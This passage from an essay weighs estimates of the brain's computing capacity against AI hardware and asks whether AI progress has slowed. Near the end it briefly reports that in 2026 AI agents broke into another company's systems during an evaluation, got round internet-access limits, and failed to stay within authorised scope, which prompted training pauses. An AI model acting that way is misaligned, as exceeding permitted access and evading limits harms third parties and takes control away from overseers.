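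Moravec checked his figure for the brain's capacity against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of that figure, and he thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because nobody knows the true fraction. If the brain's capacity were 10¹⁶ instructions per second, the fraction would be one three-thousandth, which seems no less plausible. Later programs also played better than Deep Blue while examining far fewer positions, so the computing needed to match a champion depends heavily on the software.

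Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, compared newer AI systems for vision, speech and translation with the parts of the brain that do similar work. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes his conclusion that machines running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity". But a program that labels photographs does only part of what the visual cortex does, and nobody knows how large that part is.

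### Counting synapses

The most common method counts signals. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites. When it has received enough, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other cells. The estimate is then

synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith collects many such estimates, including those of Robert Freitas, Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Kurzweil.

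| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Per spike | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1 bit | 10¹⁴ bits |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations |
| Kurzweil, 2005 (upper figure) | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 1,000 calculations | 10¹⁹ calculations |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 operation | 10¹⁵ operations |

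These estimates don't confirm one another, because they all assume that spikes through synapses are what matters. If that is wrong, all of them are wrong. They also disagree about basic facts, such as how often neurons fire, and Carlsmith thinks many of the firing rates are too high. The total is 10¹³ operations per second with 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike every ten seconds and one operation per spike, but 10¹⁷ with 10¹⁵ synapses, one spike per second and 100 operations per spike.

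Carlsmith finds the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. After talking to more than 30 experts and considering other methods, he judges it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These are personal judgments, and he warns that the experts who were willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

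### Kurzweil's lower figure

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave two estimates of the computing speed needed to simulate a human brain. The lower one, 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), is for a functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does without copying how its cells do it. He extrapolated it from models of small regions. Work on how the brain locates sounds suggested 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, needed 10⁸ cps, or 10⁴ per neuron, which comes to 10¹⁵ cps for the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. His estimate of 10¹⁶ leaves a margin above both results. The higher estimate, 10¹⁹ cps, allows 1,000 calculations for each signal to capture the complicated ways signals interact inside a neuron.

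In a 2012 book, Kurzweil no longer included the margin. He estimated that each of the cortex's pattern-recognising units needs 3,000 calculations per cycle and runs 100 cycles per second. With about 300 million units, the total is 9 × 10¹³ calculations per second, or roughly 10¹⁴. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (polymath07, 2024), a reader's review, reports that *The Singularity is Nearer* also uses 10¹⁴, a hundredth of the 2005 figure.

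Kurzweil's revised estimate of the brain's capacity, 10¹⁴ cps, almost exactly offsets the shortfall in hardware. On his later data, 1,000 dollars bought about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps in 2023. That meets his milestone of one human brain for 1,000 dollars under the new estimate, but misses it by a factor of nearly 80 under the old one. He had published the revision eleven years earlier, so it wasn't a late attempt to save the prediction, and 10¹⁴ is well within Carlsmith's range. But if he had used 10¹⁴ in his formula in 2005, it would have predicted the milestone for about 2017.

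The lower estimate of the brain's capacity has much less effect on the date of the singularity itself. Matching ten billion brains would take 10²⁴ cps instead of 10²⁶, which is 6.6 fewer doublings. At the average pace in Kurzweil's data, one doubling every 1.55 years, $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2074 instead of 2084. The lower estimate brings every milestone forward by the same ten years, whereas slower growth delays later milestones more than early ones.

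### From spiking neurons to single molecules

All these estimates leave out most of what goes on inside a cell. In *We Are the Borg*, a review of the 2024 book for The American Scholar, Sam Kean asks whether copying the connections between neurons would be enough or whether a simulation would also need the interactions of their molecules. In a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power each level of detail would require. The dates below are their estimates of when a million-dollar computer could provide it. The earlier date in each pair extends the price trend of supercomputers, and the later date extends that of ordinary computers.

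| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Predicted year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| Spikes of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical state of every part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| Small molecules in every part | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044–2087 |
| Proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 10 million | 2048–2093 |
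| Every single molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111–2201 |

The roadmap's estimate of 10¹⁸ for spiking neurons appears to be an arithmetic error. As Carlsmith points out, 10¹⁵ connections multiplied by 10 operations and 1,000 time steps per second makes 10¹⁹. The predicted dates have held up reasonably well so far. On Kurzweil's data, a million dollars bought about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ cps in 2023, and at Epoch AI's pace it will buy 10¹⁸ in about 2028, between the two predicted years. A simulation might need more precise arithmetic than the AI chip in those data performs, which would delay this by a few years.

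In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants mostly expected the necessary level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and small molecules, a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵. The participants were not a random sample, and they were asked about copying a brain, which may well take more computing than matching its abilities.

According to polymath07, Kurzweil expects that even if 10¹⁴ is too low, computers will be able to simulate the protein activity in every neuron soon after they reach it. By the roadmap's figures, that simulation would take 10²⁶ FLOP/s, a trillion times as much. Computers would need 40 doublings to get there, or 68 years at the pace Epoch AI reports.

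### What 20 watts allow

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits what it can do with them. At body temperature, Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most

20 ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations per second. (Sandberg's 2016 limit of 1.6 × 10²² is higher because he used less than half the correct value for the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.) Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because an operation can in principle avoid erasing anything, but he thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to need more operations per second than this.

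At the roadmap's higher levels, a model that tracks every molecule needs 10⁴³ FLOP/s, far more than the limit allows the brain itself to perform on its power supply. That figure measures the computation a digital computer would need to imitate the brain's chemistry. Imitating the molecules in a glass of water would also take an enormous number of operations, even though the water isn't computing anything.

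Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the physical minimum energy to handle information. Dividing 6.7 × 10²¹ by those factors leaves roughly 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which falls within Carlsmith's range. The match is only rough, because a bit of information isn't the same as a floating-point operation, but the estimate comes from measurements of energy and doesn't depend on counting synapses.

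### Neurons that compute in their branches

The synapse count treats a neuron as a simple switch that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Many neuroscientists think this badly underrates the neuron's complexity. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, preprint 2020; published in *Neuron*, 2021) measured that complexity by training artificial networks to imitate a neuron.

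Researchers fed random patterns of spikes to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large cell from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. A network with a single hidden unit could imitate a simpler model neuron, which only adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to imitate the detailed cell. Imitating it took a network designed for signals that change over time, with seven layers of 128 channels each. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, this network assigned a higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99.1% of the time.

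Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose current depends on the local voltage. The effect of one input therefore depends on which neighbouring inputs have just been active, so a single branch of the cell can respond to a combination of signals differently from the sum of its responses to each. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, estimates that one cortical neuron is equivalent to about 600 to 900 simple artificial ones.

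If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons needed a network like this, the whole brain would need roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, half a million times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. This estimate assumes that each neuron has 1,000 inputs and that each layer of its network uses the previous ten milliseconds of its input. Every millisecond, the first layer then does 1,000 × 128 × 10 multiplications and each of the other six does 128 × 128 × 10, for a total of about 2.3 million. With one addition for each multiplication, one network needs about 4.5 billion FLOP/s.

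Defenders of the lower figures reply that most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs, so multiplying by 10¹¹ exaggerates the total. The seven-layer network was also just the best that the researchers found, and a smaller one may exist. More importantly, the researchers fed the cell random inputs, and a cell may be capable of responses that the living brain rarely uses. ELSC leaves the question of which responses the brain uses to future work.

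The experiment also gives the defenders some support, because the network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model it imitated. This suggests that a simulation can safely leave out much of a neuron's electrical detail. But the test compared two models, and nobody can yet check whether the detailed one is complete, because that would require recording all the inputs to a living neuron at once. The result weakens the case for counting one operation per spike, but it doesn't show that matching human abilities takes 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

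### Chemical and analogue signals

A count of spikes through synapses leaves out other activity in the brain. Neurons also release chemicals, including more than a hundred kinds of small protein-like molecules, that spread to many cells and change how they respond. Some neurons pass current directly to each other through shared channels. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons and may do more than maintenance.

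The usual reply is that such signals are slow or widespread, so they add little to the computation a model needs. Suppose a model tracks 100 chemicals in each of a million small regions of the brain and updates each value ten times per second with 100 operations. This takes only 10¹¹ FLOP/s. If every one of 10¹¹ glial cells needs 100 operations ten times per second, they add 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The reply fails if the chemistry matters separately inside each part of each neuron, because a model then needs something like the roadmap's 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Experiments are needed to determine whether the chemistry matters at that level of detail.

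Noise makes a signal easier to digitise, because it limits how finely anyone needs to measure it. A voltage that is reliable to one part in a hundred carries less than seven bits. This weakens another objection, that the brain is analogue and noisy whereas a computer handles exact digits. A noisy brain would also never do exactly the same thing twice, so a computer only has to behave as the brain might have behaved.

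How convincing these answers are depends on where the burden of proof lies. Carlsmith found that some experts start from simple models and want evidence before adding detail, while others start from the full biology and want evidence before leaving any of it out. Better data may not settle the matter quickly. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change everything, but the methods failed to reveal how the chip processes information.

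### A brain beside a current AI chip

Nvidia's B300, the processor in its GB300 systems, performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That equals 25 brains by Moravec's estimate or Kurzweil's latest, but a quarter of a brain by Kurzweil's 2005 figure. However, speed is just one of the things a brain-like program would need.

Memory estimates vary even more than estimates of speed. The psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory experiments to estimate that people retain about 2 bits per second while awake, or some 10⁹ bits in a lifetime, which would fit on a compact disc. John von Neumann assumed that the brain stores every impulse it receives and estimated 10²⁰ bits. Another estimate in the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, 10⁸⁴³² bits, is more than any object the size of a brain could physically hold. Most theoretical estimates for a single synapse range from 0.25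 to 5 bits, so one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes, seems a reasonable allowance. A model that also lists which neurons each synapse connects would need several times more.

If each synapse passes on one spike per second, a computer also has to fetch about 100 terabytes of synapse data from memory every second. The table compares these requirements with one B300, enough B300s to hold 100 terabytes, and a cluster of 100,000. The largest AI companies already have clusters of that size.

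| | Human brain | One B300 | 350 B300s | 100,000 B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Memory (terabytes) | about 100 | 0.29 | 100 | 29,000 |
| Data fetched per second (terabytes) | about 100 | 8 | 2,800 | 800,000 |
| Power | 20 watts | 1,400 watts | 490 kilowatts | 140 megawatts |

A single chip may be fast enough to match a brain, but it holds less than a three-hundredth of the data needed. Buying 350 chips for their memory would also provide more speed than even the top of Carlsmith's range requires. The large cluster could hold the roadmap's model of every neuron's electrical state, but it would run that model at least 40 times slower than a living brain. These figures are best cases, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly and would waste some of their capacity waiting for it.

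The brain largely avoids moving data between memory and processor because each synapse stores the strength of its own connection. Engineers can compensate for this movement in computers by using more chips, or reduce it by placing memory and processing closer together. It is therefore better understood as an added hardware requirement than as a reason to reject the whole comparison, which is how critics see it.

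Electricity for the 350 chips adds about 49 dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, which is not prohibitive. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, it uses 2,800 times less energy per operation than the B300. At 10¹⁵ it uses 28 times less, and at 10¹³ the chip is more efficient. For a merger, heat matters more than the price of power, because a 1,400-watt processor would be too hot to put inside a skull. Most of the added computing would have to stay outside, as Kurzweil proposes.

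### Why equal operations don't mean equal ability

A computer that can perform as many operations per second as a brain can't do anything without software. Carlsmith compares his method to estimating how many bricks it takes to bridge a river by counting the bricks in an existing bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but not whether a better design would need fewer or how to build the bridge.

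In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, about the size of a human brain. Simulating one second took 27 processors 50 days. The processors couldn't store that many connections, so the program regenerated them whenever it needed them, and the network couldn't retain anything it might have learned. A computer four million times faster would have run the same simulation in real time, but it would not have removed this limitation.

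Moravec argued in the 1990s that computing power sets the pace of AI, but he didn't think it was enough by itself. In an exchange with Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he wrote that human intuition needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as trillions of operations per second.

Acquiring knowledge takes far more computing than using it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but its developers used about 10¹⁹ to train it. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the brain's total. GPT-4 stored more facts than any person but still failed at things most adults find easy. People also inherit the results of evolution, which the brain's total leaves out.

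Two machines that perform the same number of operations per second can also differ greatly in what they can do. A general-purpose computer with the right program can imitate any other machine of its size. People can't, and Moravec estimated that they follow arbitrary instructions at a rate of less than one per second. A cheap calculator easily beats a brain at long division, even though the brain may be doing 10¹⁵ operations per second, because almost none of those operations are available for the task.

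Kurzweil's forecast that merged people will be millions of times more intelligent depends on the estimate of the brain's capacity, because he measures the gain by comparing added capacity with biological capacity. An external computer running at 10²⁰ operations per second would add a million times the brain's capacity if the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, ten times if it performs 10¹⁹, and only a tenth if it performs 10²¹. The computer could do the same things for its owner in all three cases.

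## Whether progress in AI has slowed

Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware that matches a brain, so its date depends largely on how fast the software improves. On most published measures, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before, and it has not slowed. But those measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. There is less evidence from ordinary work, and it is much less favorable.

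### Earlier claims of a stall

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI programs could solve only toy problems, because the number of possibilities they had to search grew too quickly as problems became more realistic. Britain cut most of its funding for the field, and American military funders cut some of theirs. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These were expensive to maintain and failed on cases that the rules didn't cover, and in 1987 the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed. Lighthill was largely right about the methods of his time. Researchers took decades to build programs that learn from data which possibilities to ignore, so even a temporary stall in progress can last a long time.

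The computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that software became slower and more bloated as fast as hardware improved, and that much faster machines therefore brought few gains. He had a point about most software, but neural networks later let researchers turn extra computing directly into better results. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the psychologist Gary Marcus doubted that this would continue. He argued that larger networks would not become trustworthy and that progress needed systems that also manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Less than nine months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Language models still produce confident-sounding falsehoods, as Marcus expected, but they became far more capable without the redesign he called for.

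In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that the leading companies were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger training runs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) had already found diminishing returns. It showed that a model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing used in training, so ten times the computing cuts the error by about 11%. OpenAI released the main model discussed in the news reports as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was a modest improvement. By then, however, the company had found larger gains in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

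GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 because they had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, found that GPT-5 could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for the best earlier models. When tdo (2025) posted this result in *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter called it strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress in which AI models reached four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter was right about 2025, since OpenAI's best model reached only 55 minutes that December. But Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, a few months later than in the scenario, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

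The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was more measured than the many people who took GPT-5 as a sign of slowing. He had thought much faster progress was possible in 2025 but saw no large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Yet the length of task that models could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. On this measure, progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate.

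### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test can't show a long trend, because early models fail all of it and later ones pass all of it. Epoch AI therefore combines scores from over three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which needs at least four scores for each model. For a similar index limited to mathematics, Epoch gives the underlying formula. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

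P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. Fitting all the results together places models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point means nothing, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

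Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best score among models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch analysis found that progress sped up by about 90% in April 2024. The rates below use only the first and last model in each period, so they differ slightly from Epoch's fitted line.

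| Models compared | Period | ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (no reasoning) | March 2023 – February 2025 | 126.2 to 137.6 | 5.8 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 (best overall) | September 2024 – August 2025 | 136.6 to 150.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (best overall) | August 2025 – June 2026 | 150.0 to 162.5 | 14.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic only) | February 2024 – September 2025 | 126.5 to 146.9 | 12.9 |
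| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic only) | September 2025 – June 2026 | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22.4 |

On these figures, the late-2024 reports look accurate about only one way of improving AI. GPT-4.5 scored five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. The table also helps explain the disappointment with GPT-5. Companies now release models so often that each step looks small. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 but only 2.5 above o3-pro, released two months earlier.

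OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, about a point above Epoch's line. Most scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so this gap is not evidence of acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether an apparent change in the rate of progress was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and checking how well each predicted later ones. The curves included a straight line and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models made a one-time jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

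Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the data can't establish a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, built from a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. Epoch warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by automatically rewarding correct answers.

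According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, Stanford's long-running study of AI concluded in November 2026 that scaling is hitting limits. That is compatible with a steady index, provided companies keep finding gains outside ever larger training runs, as they have since 2024.

### Time horizons

METR uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes skilled people. It times them on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes their average time on each task as its length. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It was 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months.

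The two measures are consistent. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, so linear growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

However, succeeding half the time is far from reliable. GPT-5's horizon fell from 137 minutes at 50% success to 25 minutes when METR required 80%. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, requiring 99% would cut the horizon to about half a minute. Anyone who hands over a two-hour job and can't easily check the result needs a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%.

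The estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the time between doublings. A bias that grows with task length could still distort the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most able people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

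By May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few tasks that long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave results from a larger set of tasks, including longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

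### Tests with ceilings and errors

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's collection of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but no plausible correction would eliminate so large a rise.

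ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the aim by playing. People can solve all of the games. By the ARC Prize Foundation's figures, the best model scored 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it remembers) and 99.9% with another. The 62.7% is the score to compare with earlier results, because it comes from the Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. The other harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. The gap suggests that much of Astra's remaining weakness was in keeping track of a long game.

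Errors in a benchmark can also make progress look slower than it is. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI audited the 138 that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 correctly might therefore score only about 84%. Another commenter on tdo's post had faulted *AI 2027* for forecasting 85% by August 2025, when models had reached only 75%. But 85% may have been more than a model could score by solving the problems correctly. However, OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores.

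AI still scores well below the maximum on some tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark built on a complex board game, and the first results suggested that AI struggles to improve at a task through repeated attempts. People routinely improve this way at work.

### Real research tasks

Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because their makers have to choose well-defined tasks that a program can grade. He first argued that runaway progress is not imminent in a September essay called *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, in which he interpreted OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as essentially flat. His November essay uses newer data from OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI can complete research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long,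 respectively.

Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. That could leave a factor of only three or four to explain. But Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

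OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by contrast, suggests that progress has continued. Between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

A rough calculation shows how both accounts can be right. Treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and assume that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time the length doubles, much as METR's curves do. The horizons are then:

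| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely moves. On this reading, the agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are shaky because the method extrapolates from long tasks down to tasks of a few minutes. They do happen to match Naam's estimate for October, which he had adjusted upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

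Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

AI use outside the AI companies lags further behind. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites research estimating that Americans spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, and a Stanford survey that found the use of agents was still in single digits in almost every business function. These figures mostly reflect how slowly companies reorganise, so they would look much the same for a while whether or not the technology had stalled.

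### How far AI speeds up its own development

If AI does a growing share of AI research, progress could accelerate even as each improvement gets harder. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although the ratings behind these figures came from Anthropic's own models. The figures don't measure how much Claude sped up the work.

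Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it didn't believe it had reached this point, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion). Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, but put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

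METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to the findings quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

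The disagreement with the system card is smaller than it looks. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If the total speedup is a factor of 2, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8, less than a doubling but above Anthropic's minimum of 1.5.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public scores in the table above show Anthropic speeding up by a factor of 1.7. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, it was three points behind GPT-5, and Naam points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. Without those three points, the factor is about 1.4. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the gain. METR's higher figure includes three unreleased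 models, which nobody outside the company can test.

Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity are harder to use as evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with the most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that calibrated answers are hard to get. In METR's randomised study, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

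Pinker's point about slow experiments applies here too. If waiting for them takes 45% of the time needed to develop a model, a twelvefold gain in everything else yields only a doubling overall:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

A commenter in a discussion of an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa described the same effect in product development, where programmers could test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

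OpenAI's results are more modest, with only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Still, its researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing when asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months.

On this evidence, some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but runaway acceleration is unproven. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

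### The deliberate pauses of 2026

Some of the slowing in 2026 was intentional. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September, after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

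Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down, arguing that capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to understand and control them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump did not. A company has commercial reasons to describe its products as powerful, but halting training and withholding a model are expensive, so they are unlikely to be just advertising.

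A pause and a technical stall can look alike from outside because both leave a gap between releases, but in a stall the newest internal models are hardly better than the old ones. METR found the opposite at Anthropic, where three successively trained models had gone unreleased. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a regular record of it could reveal a slowdown that release dates don't show.

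The pauses were also short. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi found more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. OpenAI's researchers spent 77% more documented working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, and this shift of effort may last longer than the pauses.

### What this means for a merger

Allen and Greaves assumed that advances in software would first require an understanding of cognition. This has proved wrong for tasks with checkable answers, but it may still be true for what models do badly, such as judging which research question is worth asking or learning from a few attempts. Human-level AI requires fixing those weaknesses, and nobody knows whether more of the same training will do so.

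The record supports a singularity through machines alone more than it supports the merger Kurzweil predicts. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a model can make thousands of attempts and a computer can check each one within seconds. Brain implants take longer to test, because surgeons may wait years to learn whether the electrodes in a patient still work.

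## Whether a living brain can be joined to a computer

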